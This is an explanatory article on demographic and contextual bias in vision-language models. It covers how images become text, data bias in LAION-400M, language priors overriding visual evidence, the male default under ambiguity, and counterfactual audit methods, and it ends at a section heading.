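# Bias in vision-language models and the accounts they give of people and events in sensitive settings

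## What is a vision-language model, and when is its account of a person or event biased?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video frames together with text and produces text. A user can give it a photograph and ask for a caption, or give it an hour of security footage and ask what happened. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) lists captioning personal photos, summarising news images and reading medical scans among the uses. The person who reads the output may never have seen the picture, so the text may be all they know of the event. Researchers call a VLM biased when that text changes because of who appears in the picture, or because of surroundings irrelevant to the question.

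### From pixels to sentences

Most current VLMs consist of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder commonly cuts the picture into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each square into a vector (a list of numbers). A picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 vectors. The encoder's layers then mix information across the squares, so the vector for a square showing part of a sleeve also reflects the arm and the surrounding scene.

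The connector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. It can be as simple as a single matrix of learned numbers, as in LLaVA, an early open conversational VLM described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba's AI team Qwen (2025), uses a two-layer network that also merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one, so the visual information is partly compressed before it reaches the language model. Qwen first trained this connector alone, on about 67 billion tokens (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a piece of an image), and then trained all three parts together.

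The language model writes its answer one token at a time. In the notation of *Vision Inference Former* (2026), Z is the sequence made of the image's converted vectors followed by the user's prompt, and at each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token given Z and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

p(o₁ | Z) × p(o₂ | o₁, Z) × … × p(oₙ | o₁, …, oₙ₋₁, Z)

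This formula does not distinguish reporting from guessing. Training rewards the model for predicting the next word in its examples, whether that word names something visible or just something usual. Earlier words also influence later ones. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* that a language model that has begun a caption with "A woman" may then reproduce gender stereotypes. Similarly, a caption that starts with "A burglar" is more likely to continue with "forces" than with "opens".

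### CLIP and the scoring of matches

Many VLMs use an image encoder from a model that does not generate text. One such model is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues developed at OpenAI and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP scores how well an image and a piece of text match. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is higher when they point in closer directions.

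The researchers collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and used them to train the model contrastively, in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch of N pairs, training raised the scores of the N true pairs and lowered the scores of the N² − N mismatched ones, which number over a billion at that batch size.

To classify a picture, a user writes a list of labels and takes the one the model scores highest, so the result depends on the list. Radford and colleagues tested this on 10,000 face photographs, adding labels such as "thief", "suspicious person" and "gorilla" to a list of race and gender categories. The top label was crime-related for 16.5% of the images of men and 9.8% of those of women. About 14% of the images of Black people received a non-human label, compared with under 8% for every other group. When they added the label "child", keeping the pictures and the model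 the same, the share of images of children aged three to nine that received a crime-related or non-human label fell from 35.0% to 4.3%.

### Why video arrives as still frames

A three-minute clip recorded at 30 frames a second contains 5,400 frames. By default, Google samples one frame a second for its Gemini models, which leaves 180. At 258 tokens per frame, that is more than 46,000 tokens. Denser sampling quickly increases the computation required because, as *Efficient Video Sampling* (2025) notes, computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

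In video sampled at one frame a second, a shove that lasts 0.4 seconds has a 60% chance of falling between two frames. Google warns in its documentation that fast action can lose detail this way. The model cannot recover a critical frame that the sampler skipped, and *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (2026) names unsupported answers as one result. Developers also pool or merge tokens to save space, which can erase small objects and short events even from the frames that remain, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). Some newer Gemini models offer an alternative mode that lets the model choose which stretches of video to load and the frame rate for each.

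Frame sampling is only part of the problem. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions about videos in which a brief event decides the answer. In a sample of 300 videos that the researchers timed, 87.7% of these events lasted a second or less. The best of 34 models answered 39.6% of the questions correctly. The marking was strict, since a multiple-choice answer counted only if the model chose correctly every time the question was repeated with its options shuffled (four times for four options). But the models still made many errors on a subset where human reviewers judged the sampled frames sufficient to answer.

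### Description, inference and recommendation

"A person climbs through a window" is a description that anyone can check against the picture. "The person lives there" is an inference about something the picture does not directly show. "Call the police" is a recommendation, which adds a judgement about what someone should do. A VLM produces all three in the same confident prose, and a single noun can add an inference to what still looks like a description. In "A burglar climbs through a window," the word "burglar" is an accusation.

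Inference is often reasonable. For example, someone shaking out a wet umbrella has probably been in the rain. An inference becomes a problem when it is unsupported, meaning that it states something about a person or event that the image or recording does not show. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) lists the usual subjects of such statements in captions written by people: what someone is doing, their ethnicity, their goal, their relationship to others in the picture, and their status or occupation. People make these inferences very easily. In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017), Dutch, German and English descriptions of one photograph all identified a woman as the grandmother.

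The form of a question can also affect whether the answer is biased. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covers the safety of the company's first widely available model with image input. It reports that when testers made early versions choose between given options and explain the choice, stereotypes and assumptions with no basis in the image or the prompt often appeared. A forced-choice question requires the model to make an inference even when the image doesn't support one.

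### Five ways to distort one scene

In an invented scene, a doorbell camera records a person in a hooded jacket trying a key in the front door at eleven at night. The door stays shut. The person walks to a ground-floor window, slides it up by hand and climbs in, while a second person stands on the pavement with a torch. Nothing in view shows who lives in the house.

| Distortion | Sentence in the account | What the clip contains |
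|---|---|---|
| Wrong role assignment | "The person with the torch opens the window." | The person in the jacket opens it. The other one stands by. |
| Invented detail | "The person levers the frame with a crowbar." | Two hands and no tool. |
| Omission | "A person walks up to the house and climbs in through a window." | The same person first tried a key in the door. |
| Loaded wording | "A hooded figure creeps up and slips inside." | Someone in a hooded jacket walks up and climbs in. |
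| A verdict the image cannot support | "A burglary is in progress." | No evidence of who lives there or who gave permission. |

Role assignment is the model's account of who acted, who was acted upon and who only stood by. An error in it can present a bystander as a suspect even if the account describes every object and movement correctly. A reviewer who has the clip can catch both this error and the one about the crowbar.

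An omission is harder to catch because every word of the shortened account is true. The key matters because it suggests a resident who is locked out. Wang and colleagues note that a caption covers only the most salient parts of a picture, and that salience is subjective. In their example, a system might mention a paintbrush only when a light-skinned person holds it. Word choice can also bias a caption, since "creeps" and "walks" may describe the same four steps. Wang and colleagues point out that captioning systems attach adjectives and verbs to particular people from a practically unlimited vocabulary, so nobody can list the harmful wordings in advance.

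### Bias, error and the difference between them

Demographic bias is a difference in output caused by the apparent race, gender, age, disability or similar trait of a person shown. These traits are called "apparent" because the model judges them only from appearance. Perceived race or gender is the category that a viewer or a model assigns from a person's looks, and it may differ from the person's own identity.

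The cleanest way to think about it is with counterfactual images, matched images that differ, as far as possible, only in one trait. Suppose the window clip exists in two versions, one with a Black person in the jacket and one with a white person, and a model describes each version 100 times. (Repetition is necessary because a model that samples its words can produce a different account on each run.)

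If the crowbar turns up in 30 accounts of each version, the model is inaccurate and makes unsupported statements, but the crowbar is not evidence of demographic bias. If it turns up in 30 accounts of one version and 10 of the other, the model has these faults and also shows demographic bias. If the accounts of one version regularly leave out the key, the model shows demographic bias even if nothing it wrote is false. We can't distinguish these cases from an accuracy score alone. The 39.6% in *Moment-Video*, for instance, measures error over all the questions and doesn't show whether the errors affect some groups more than others.

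Some differences between descriptions are appropriate. A user may need to know that one picture shows "a woman" and the other "a man", and Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, cite research in which blind and low-vision people wanted racial descriptors in some contexts. The worrying differences are in what the text says the person is doing, intends or deserves. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, count a difference as bias when it leads to representational harm and perpetuates stereotypes. Wang and colleagues find the word "bias" underspecified and instead measure five harms: imposing an identity on people, presenting social groups as natural kinds, stereotyping, erasing and demeaning. Defining bias as a difference makes it easier to test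 for, but leaves open how much a given difference matters.

Contextual bias is a difference in output caused by setting, clothing, objects, lighting or place that is irrelevant to the question asked. An account shows this bias if it changes from "intruder" to "resident" when a hooded jacket is replaced with a raincoat, or a peeling window frame with a freshly painted one. Deciding whether a detail is relevant takes judgement. Darkness, for example, affects whether the camera caught a tool in someone's hand but has very little to do with who lives in the house.

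### What a fair answer to an ambiguous image looks like

If the clip does not show whether the person is a resident or a burglar, we cannot judge the model's answer by its accuracy. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024), whose PAIRS image set includes such a person at a window, proposes two other standards. Under "ambiguity-in, ambiguity-out", a model that lacks the information should answer that the image does not settle the question. "Ambiguity-in, consistency-out" applies when a cue in the image makes one answer more likely. The model may then favour that answer, but it should give the same distribution of answers whoever is shown. For example, if a key in the door leads the model to answer "resident" in 80 of 100 runs for a white man, it should do so in about 80 of 100 for a Black woman.

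Consistency is a weaker requirement than accuracy, since a model that calls everyone a burglar is consistent but wrong about most people. But consistency can be tested even when there is no right answer to check against. Howard and colleagues had models rate people's job performance from a picture, a task they advise against in practice, and argued that the ratings should follow the same distribution for every group, even though nobody could verify any individual rating.

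Requiring a model to admit ambiguity is a stricter standard, and a better one for the window clip, because even the key doesn't show whose house it is. But the standard is easy to weaken when scoring answers. Fraser and Kiritchenko score one answer as +1, the opposite as −1 and a refusal as 0, and they treat an average of zero as unbiased. A model that picks at random also averages zero, even though each answer claims something the picture doesn't show. A model can also fail by refusing to answer more often for one group than for another, so refusals should be compared across groups just as answers are.

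### History

Early research studied captioning systems that wrote one sentence per picture. In *Women also Snowboard* (2018), Burns, Hendricks and colleagues showed that these systems often inferred a person's gender from the surroundings, such as a laptop or a kitchen. Their baseline system used the wrong gender in 34.1% of its captions for images of women and 4.2% for images of men. In other captions the gender was right, but heat maps showed that the system had relied on parts of the image other than the person. Zhao and colleagues (2021) collected labels for the perceived gender and skin colour of 28,315 people in COCO, a standard captioning dataset. Captions for lighter-skinned people scored slightly better on two of three quality measures, and word choice differed even after the researchers controlled for visual differences between images. These gaps were larger in the newer systems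 of the time than in older ones.

From 2023 onwards, conversational models changed what bias researchers had to study. LLaVA joined CLIP's image encoder to a language model that could follow instructions, and OpenAI made image input in GPT-4 available to a broad public in September 2023. By November 2025, Qwen3-VL accepted up to 256,000 tokens of mixed text, images and video at once. Researchers could once learn a good deal by counting "man" and "woman" in single sentences, but that count captures little of what a current model can write about a stranger, which may be a full page that attributes motives and gives advice.

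## Where does the bias come from?

An image doesn't show a stranger's motive, so a model that attributes one is adding it. The addition comes from training on pictures and captions gathered from the web and on the far larger body of text behind the language model, and from later tuning that steers the model towards answers people prefer. Researchers have blamed web data for years, but until 2025 nobody had labelled the people in a whole web-scale dataset, so nobody could measure how closely a model's bias follows the bias in its data.

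### The people in LAION-400M

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web, and developers have trained several open versions of CLIP on it. The text is mostly alt-text, the short description that a web page stores with an image. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the roughly 376 million pairs they could still download.

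A detection program drew 276,824,258 bounding boxes, rectangles that each enclose one person. The researchers discarded boxes with a side under 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels become unreliable at that size, and kept about 200 million. Three small VLMs then labelled the perceived gender in a sample of three million boxes. From these, the researchers selected 100,000 examples to train a classifier, and the three models had agreed on nearly all of them. The classifier then labelled all 200 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear.

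To label race, the researchers took the extra step of searching the alt-text for words, such as country names, connected with each of seven racial categories. They kept a person's picture only if all three VLMs also assigned it to that category, then trained a second classifier on these pictures. This classifier labeled about 28% of the boxes as showing white people, roughly four times the share for Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes showed too little to assign a race. Men appeared in about 42% of the boxes and women in 35%.

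The researchers then searched the alt-text for 63 crime-related words, such as "burglar", "thug" and "suspect". In pictures with a match, the share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% higher than in the whole dataset, or about three times as high. The share of Black people was 51% higher and the share of men 57% higher, while the shares of white and East Asian people were both 22% lower.

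A person pictured with a crime word in the alt-text may not have committed a crime. The list also includes "prosecution", "acquittal" and "warrant", so a photograph of a defence lawyer could count. Contrastive training doesn't separate these cases, because it trains the model to match each picture to its whole caption. The model therefore learns much the same association from a lawyer's face captioned with the word "fraud" as it would from a fraudster's.

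Filtering also skews such a dataset's sample of the web. According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), the makers of LAION's larger collection used OpenAI's CLIP to score candidate image-text pairs and dropped the poor matches. Any bias in CLIP's scoring could therefore affect the data that later models learn from.

### What the 60–70% figure means

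To link the dataset to model behaviour, Girrbach's team examined about 2,600 words for kinds of people and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they collected the captions containing it, kept those whose pictures showed only women or only men, and used the share that showed women as the measure of the word's bias in the data.

For a CLIP model, they measured how much better the word *c* matched pictures of women (F) than pictures of men (M):

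d(c) = [mean cosine similarity of c with F − mean cosine similarity of c with M] ÷ standard deviation over all the pictures

They then fitted a straight line to the points, one per word, with data bias on one axis and model bias on the other. On the larger of their two word lists, the line accounted for 57%, 64% or 71% of the variance in model bias, depending on the test pictures, with the highest value coming from LAION-400M's own pictures. They repeated this with two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, by counting how often it drew a woman for each word. The line accounted for 63% and 64% of the variance. The paper summarises these results as data bias accounting for 60–70% of gender bias in the models.

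The 60–70% figure describes variation between words. If the captions pair "nurse" mostly with women and "sailor" mostly with men, the model's associations tend to lean the same ways, roughly in proportion. The figure doesn't mean that the data caused 60–70% of the bias, or that cleaning the data would remove that much. For example, a model that doubled every imbalance in its data would still fit a straight line perfectly. Nobody retrained the models on altered data, which would directly test cause.

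About a third of the variance remains unexplained, and fitting curves instead of straight lines explains only one to three percentage points more. Some of the rest may come from indirect links, since a word that seldom appears with pictures of men can still pick up a male association from words that often do. Data sampling, model training and label errors may also contribute. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with non-white people. The fit therefore supports a conclusion only about gender, despite the striking crime-word counts by race. The fit also concerns CLIP and Stable Diffusion, neither of which writes descriptions.

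The labels also have weaknesses. Two people labelled 648 of the images by hand, and their agreement with the race classifier averaged 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed with each other at 0.65, so the classifier does about as well as a human on a question with no firm answer. The separate gender classifier sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden, a mistake that resembles the bias under study. The race classifier learned from pictures that the researchers had found through regional keywords, so it may partly recognise dress and setting, which would distort any count of what appears alongside each group.

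### More data, better data or a bigger model

If bias comes from the data, training a larger model on the same data should not remove it. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested this on 194 CLIP-type models. One of its tests, UrbanCars, measures contextual bias without people. Each image shows a city or country car on a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. A model's score is its accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations of car, background and object. Accuracy is typically low when the surroundings don't match the car.

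In comparisons where only model size differed, larger models gained 2.6 points on ordinary image recognition and lost 4.2 points on this worst-case score. The comparisons split almost evenly between gains and losses, so size probably didn't reliably help. Data made more difference. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered and enriched dataset, averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered web crawl of similar size. The two groups of models also differed in design, but comparisons that varied only the dataset tended to favour larger and better-filtered data too.

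In social bias tests, *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, 2025) likewise identified the source of the training data as the key determinant of bias. This is one reason some proposed fixes start by rebalancing the data.

### When expectation overrides the picture

A VLM's language model adds a second set of associations. Its language prior is what it predicts from text patterns alone. Priors help a model recognise a half-hidden bicycle, but they cause errors when the picture shows something unusual.

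Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested this with altered versions of familiar things, such as a dog with five legs, an Adidas-style shoe with four stripes, and a chessboard with an extra row. They asked five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, neutral questions such as how many legs the animal has. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures and related visual puzzles, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers would have been correct for the familiar versions. On questions about animal legs, accuracy was 2.12%.

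The researchers suspect that the errors arise after the image is encoded, when bias in the language model interferes. A simple classifier they trained on the output of VLM image encoders counted the legs correctly 95.26% of the time, so such encoders can capture the extra leg. Printing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by another two to six points, which suggests that text associations contributed. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.14% and more than halved the share of answers that matched the prior, so the background had been helping to prompt the familiar answer.

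Some of the errors did not come from outside knowledge. In one task, the models had to count the marks in a single odd cell of a newly invented grid, and 43% of their answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. Asking the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, helped very little. The researchers found similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4, but those are also 2025 models, so the scores are weak evidence of exactly how well current models perform.

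None of these pictures tests demographic bias, but a captioning model can make the same kind of mistake about a person as about the five-legged dog. It can write "woman" because the setting is a kitchen, or "burglar" because a hooded figure is at a dark window, even when details in the picture suggest otherwise.

### Where the right evidence gets lost

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, tried to locate the point at which the wrong word wins. In their main example, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model must complete the sentence "Some women are playing __ on the beach." From the text alone, "volleyball" is the likely choice. The researchers measured the strength of this prior by comparing the probability of the model's text-only guess with that of the correct word:

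prior strength = P(guess) ÷ [P(guess) + P(correct word)]

For instance, if the model gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 and "soccer" 0.05 before it receives the image, the prior strength is about 0.92.

The researchers divided the task into four stages, ending with the completion itself, and tested the first three with yes-or-no questions. Among cases where the model's text-only guess was wrong, they then compared those where it kept that guess after receiving the image ("biased" cases) with those where it corrected itself. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google.

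| Stage | Example question | Correct in biased cases | Correct in corrected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the relevant evidence | Is anyone playing soccer? | 92.9% | 98.7% |
| Connect it to the right people | Are the women playing soccer? | 87.5% | 94.4% |
| Reject the misleading alternative | Are the women playing volleyball? | 16.1% | 59.8% |

Across four models, the gap between the two kinds of case averaged about 10 points for finding the evidence, 11 for connecting it and 34 for rejecting the alternative. In many biased cases, then, the model would answer yes when asked whether the women were playing soccer and also when asked whether they were playing volleyball. Part of this may be a general tendency to answer yes, since "no" is the correct answer only at the rejection stage. Either way, a model can give the right fact when asked and still put the wrong one in its description. With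 a security clip, a model might correctly answer that the man has a key and still write that he broke in.

Even when a model answered all the stage questions correctly, its accuracy in completing the sentence was 2 to 8 points lower if the prior was very strong, though some of these figures are based on fewer than 60 examples. The researchers also rewrote sentences to weaken the prior, changing "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her". In some cases, this alone changed the model's answer. Because the researchers selected those cases, the experiment shows that the effect occurs but doesn't measure how often. They use the four stages to sort errors and don't claim that a VLM works through them in order.

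### Why a blurred image gives priors more room

Fang and colleagues found that larger models often overcame a misleading prior when the picture plainly contradicted it, and they suggest incomplete or ambiguous evidence as a harder test. Bayes' rule explains why, since the odds after looking at a picture are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the visual evidence.

Suppose a building site makes "man" nine times as likely as "woman". A sharp photograph of a woman's face might favour "woman" by 1,000 to 1, which far outweighs the prior. If blur weakens that evidence to 2 to 1, the final odds are 9 to 2 in favour of "man", or about 82%, even though the visible evidence still points to a woman. In a picture taken from behind, the evidence may be 1 to 1, so the answer depends only on the prior. Training a VLM to predict likely words pushes it towards similar answers, though it doesn't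 do this calculation explicitly.

The way a model chooses words can then exaggerate the bias. If a model always gives its most probable answer and "man" has a 60% probability, it will say "man" every time. Ambiguous images are also common in settings where errors can do serious harm. For example, security footage may be shot at night, and the people in an image may be far away or wearing helmets or masks.

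### The default to male

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested how VLMs respond to pictures with no clear sign of gender. They used an image generator to make pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations, 60 for each, and had a person remove any with visible gender markers. They then showed the pictures to four open VLMs with seven to eight billion parameters each.

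Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe what the person was doing. The fourth, a version of LLaVA, sometimes mentioned it, nearly always by writing "man" or "he". The researchers then asked each model to guess, in one word, whether the person was male or female.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Guesses of "male", range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7% | 100% |
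| Pilot | 7.0% | 58–88% |
| Florist | 66.0% | 82–88% |
| Librarian | 84.9% | 52–78% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40–73% |
| Make-up artist | 98.0% | 12–40% |

A general assumption that people are male appears to have overridden the usual stereotype that hairdressers are female here. Make-up artist was the only female-dominated job for which all four models mostly guessed "female", and no model mostly guessed "female" for any male-dominated job.

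The researchers built the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS) to measure gender associations in the numbers inside a model as it processes an image, rather than in its answers. They start with a balanced list of male-associated words, such as "father", and female-associated words, such as "wife", each represented by a vector. At a given layer, they take the vector for one piece of the image and project it into the same space as the words. They then find the 20 nearest words, count each female word as +1 and each male word as −1, and take the average. If 14 of the 20 are female and 6 are male, the score is (14 − 6) ÷ 20 = +0.4. The score for the whole image is the average for the 5% of pieces that lean most strongly in either direction.

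For construction workers and firefighters, the scores leaned male from the early layers to the last. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the scores leaned female in the middle of the network, but this lean weakened sharply near the end and in some cases became male. The female lean also weakened for nurses and make-up artists, but it remained in the final layer. The researchers found no occupation for which the scores leaned male inside the network but the model usually answered female.

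Clothing color also affected the gender lean, which is a form of contextual bias. Changing a construction worker's hat from blue to pink roughly halved the male lean, and changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female lean.

Several checks support LALS. Shuffling the gender labels on the word list removed 98% of the signal, and scenes without people scored close to zero. Adding a "female" direction to the vectors in the middle of the network could change a male answer to female, while a random change of the same size had no such effect. But the scores depend on a projection into word space that the researchers have not fully tested, especially for early layers.

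The pictures are another possible weakness. The paper cites evidence that a leading image generator disproportionately draws men when prompted for "a human". A faceless figure could therefore still have a male build, even after a human check. Real photographs gave similar results, but the researchers tried them only for construction workers and nurses.

The cause of the male default is still unknown. Men only moderately outnumber women in LAION-400M, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that frequency alone could produce such a consistent result across occupations. The model's gender associations with job names in text don't explain it either. When they gave a model the names of female-stereotyped jobs without pictures, the female lean grew in the late layers instead of collapsing. They conclude that the collapse is specific to how the model processes images.

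### Polite in clear cases, biased in unclear ones

After pretraining, the initial training stage, developers usually tune a model on examples of good answers or on people's ratings. This step, called alignment, is probably why most of the models in the LALS study wrote "the person" when asked for a description, but it didn't remove the underlying associations. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared Qwen2-VL-7B before and after tuning and found the late loss of the female signal in both versions, though it was milder before tuning. In this one model, pretraining created the pattern and tuning strengthened it. An audit that relies on open descriptions, or counts a refusal as a fair answer, can miss this pattern.

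Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found a larger split in a text-only model, Llama 3 70B. To test for explicit racial stereotypes, they asked the model whether it agreed that "black" was related to "revolver". To test for implicit ones, they asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", where an unbiased model would give the stereotyped pairing about half the time. Alignment reduced agreement with the explicit stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised the rate of stereotyped pairings from 64.1% to 91.4%.

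The researchers argue that the aligned model's caution depends on recognising that race is at issue. "Black" can also mean a colour, and in a smaller Llama 3 model, the aligned version's internal vectors for the word resembled those for a colour, while the version before alignment carried both meanings. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of the colour words, the 70B model's rate of stereotyped pairings fell to 38.5%. When they replaced the smaller model's vectors for "black" and "white" with ones from a prompt clearly about race, its rate fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

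If the aligned model takes "black" as a colour, its link with guilt may reflect colour symbolism in English more than an association with Black people. Prompts that explicitly mentioned colour gave almost the same rate, 93.6%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the model's caution depends on obvious cues than that alignment made it more racist. That dependence would still be a problem for images, because a model might be careful with a clear portrait but not with a figure in the dark, where the prior is also strongest.

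### Stereotypes that cross languages

Associations from English captions can also reach users who never write in English. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, compared four multilingual CLIP-type models in ten languages, measuring how strongly the models matched photographs of different groups with phrases about crime, trustworthiness and power.

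NLLB-CLIP illustrates how a stereotype could pass from one language to another. Its developers kept CLIP's image encoder, which had learned from English captions, and attached a single text encoder for about 200 languages. They then trained the combination on machine-translated English captions. As a result, the model represents a Finnish phrase much like its English equivalent and associates it with the same pictures. Finnish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", but this does little to prevent gender bias if the link between the phrase and pictures of men came from English. Al Sahili and colleagues report that NLLB-CLIP and SigLIP-2, which share one encoder across languages, carried English gender stereotypes into gender-neutral languages, while models with looser connections between languages largely avoided this. Languages with strong grammatical gender, such as Spanish, showed more bias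 of every kind they measured. In Xhosa, for which captions are scarce, SigLIP-2 strengthened the crime associations it had acquired from English.

These results need replication. In an earlier version of the paper, the text and the tables give different figures for the same comparisons, and the researchers used an AI model to translate the test phrases and had people check only a few. The explanation also doesn't fully account for M-CLIP, one of the models that mostly avoided the transfer. Its developers trained its text encoder to reproduce the English CLIP's vectors for translated sentences, which should carry stereotypes across as well.

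Studies of text-only models report more varied results. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares English with Swahili and concludes that bias changes form between languages instead of simply transferring. The same model produced different rates of stereotypes and different sentiment in the two languages. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier work and likewise finds no single pattern across languages. Training data may explain the difference. A text model learns about refugees in Swahili partly from what Swahili speakers have written, whereas NLLB-CLIP learned its Swahili from translated English captions. In either case, finding no bias in English does not guarantee an unbiased answer for a user who asks about the same picture in another language.

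## How is the bias measured, and which measurements can be trusted?

In a bias test, the choice of language, pictures, question, answer format or scoring method can create a difference between groups or hide one. The most dependable design is a counterfactual audit, in which a model describes matched images that differ in one trait of the person shown.

### A counterfactual audit, step by step

Suppose a security company wants to know whether a VLM describes people as threatening because of their apparent race. The audit has six steps.

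1. Choose scenes from the setting where the company will use the model, with enough variety in place, lighting and activity that no handful of pictures decides the result.
2. Make two versions of each scene, one with person A and one with person B. The two should differ in apparent race and match in age, clothing, pose and expression. People who don't know the purpose of the test should check this.
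3. Use the same prompt, model version and settings for both versions.
4. Run each version several times.
5. Score the descriptions by a rule fixed in advance, without telling the scorer which version each one describes.
6. Compare the two versions of each scene with each other, and only then average over scenes.

For scene i, let aᵢ be the share of runs in which the model describes person A as threatening, and bᵢ the same share for person B. Over n scenes, the mean paired difference is

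D = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

A value of 0 means no average difference, and +0.05 means the model describes A as threatening five percentage points more often. A dark alley may raise both aᵢ and bᵢ, but the subtraction removes any effect the two versions share.

More runs make each aᵢ and bᵢ more precise, but they don't add scenes. A thousand descriptions of five scenes still provide evidence about only those five. The same limit applies to the study by Howard and colleagues, even though it collected 57 million responses.

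### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor tests 200 matched scenes and counts a version of a scene as "threatening" if most of its descriptions call the person threatening or something equivalent.

| | Threatening with person B | Not threatening with person B |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatening with person A** | 30 scenes | 14 scenes |
| **Not threatening with person A** | 4 scenes | 152 scenes |

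The model describes A as threatening in 44 scenes (22%) and B in 34 (17%). The mean paired difference is (14 − 4) ÷ 200 = 0.05, or five percentage points.

Only the 18 scenes in which the two versions got different results help show whom the model treats worse. The other 182 each add zero to the sum. If the model had called both people threatening in 130 scenes instead of 30, and neither in 52, both rates would be 50 points higher, but the difference would still be five points. The 182 scenes do affect the size of the bias, because a surplus of ten scenes is a smaller bias in 200 scenes than in 20.

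If the trait made no difference, each of the 18 scenes would be as likely to go against A as against B, like a coin toss. The probability of 14 or more going against A would be

(3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁸ = 4,048 ÷ 262,144 ≈ 0.015

The five numbers in the bracket give the number of ways to get 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18 heads in 18 tosses. A two-sided test also includes equally lopsided results against B, which doubles the probability to about 0.03. This is the exact McNemar test. An auditor who ignored the matching and compared 44 out of 200 with 34 out of 200 as separate samples would get a p-value of about 0.21 and could miss the bias.

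The p-value doesn't measure the size of the bias. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from one to nine points, so the true effect could be trivial or quite serious. The evidence would also be much weaker if the auditor had tested 20 words and reported only "threatening", because on average one test in 20 gives a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

### When the photographs are not matched

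Many tests compare ordinary, unmatched photographs of men and women. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to guess the gender of people in four widely used image sets of this kind. The classifiers were right 71–81% of the time when given only a list of the objects in the picture, and 58–66% of the time when given the picture with the person blacked out. Chance is 50%. On these image sets, a model that reacts only to objects or settings, such as tennis rackets or kitchens, would therefore appear to react to gender.

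The researchers then asked VLMs questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and took the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. They altered something other than the person's gender, measured this gap again and calculated the change:

Δ = 100 × |original gap − new gap| ÷ |original gap|

Blacking out 10% of the objects changed Qwen2-VL-7B's gap by 41% on one image set. Slightly blurring the background changed LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap by 166% on another. Colour changes usually had less effect, and brightness changes moved the gap by less than 10% in every case. Brightness was also the least predictive of gender, which fits the explanation that the surroundings were driving the scores. On one image set, masking some objects moved Qwen2-VL-7B from the least biased model to the second most biased.

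The percentages can exaggerate changes when the original gap is small, since a change from 1 point to 2.7 points counts as 170%. Some of the movement is probably also noise. When the researchers masked 10%, 20% and 30% of the objects, Qwen2-VL-7B's gap on the same image set changed by 41%, 2% and 69%. The change should grow more steadily if the model simply depended on the objects. Small differences in a ranking based on these percentages are therefore poor grounds for choosing a model.

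Hirota and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting Δ beside every bias score, since it is useful to know how stable a score is. They also suggest that a model with a gap of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. But a large bias can be stable. In their example, a 50% change would raise the second model's gap to 0.045 at most, and a 10% change would lower the first model's gap only to the same value.

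Unmatched photographs are still useful for estimating the difference that people encounter in practice, when men and women appear in their usual surroundings. But that estimate mixes demographic with contextual bias, so a developer can't tell from it which one to fix.

### Changing only the face

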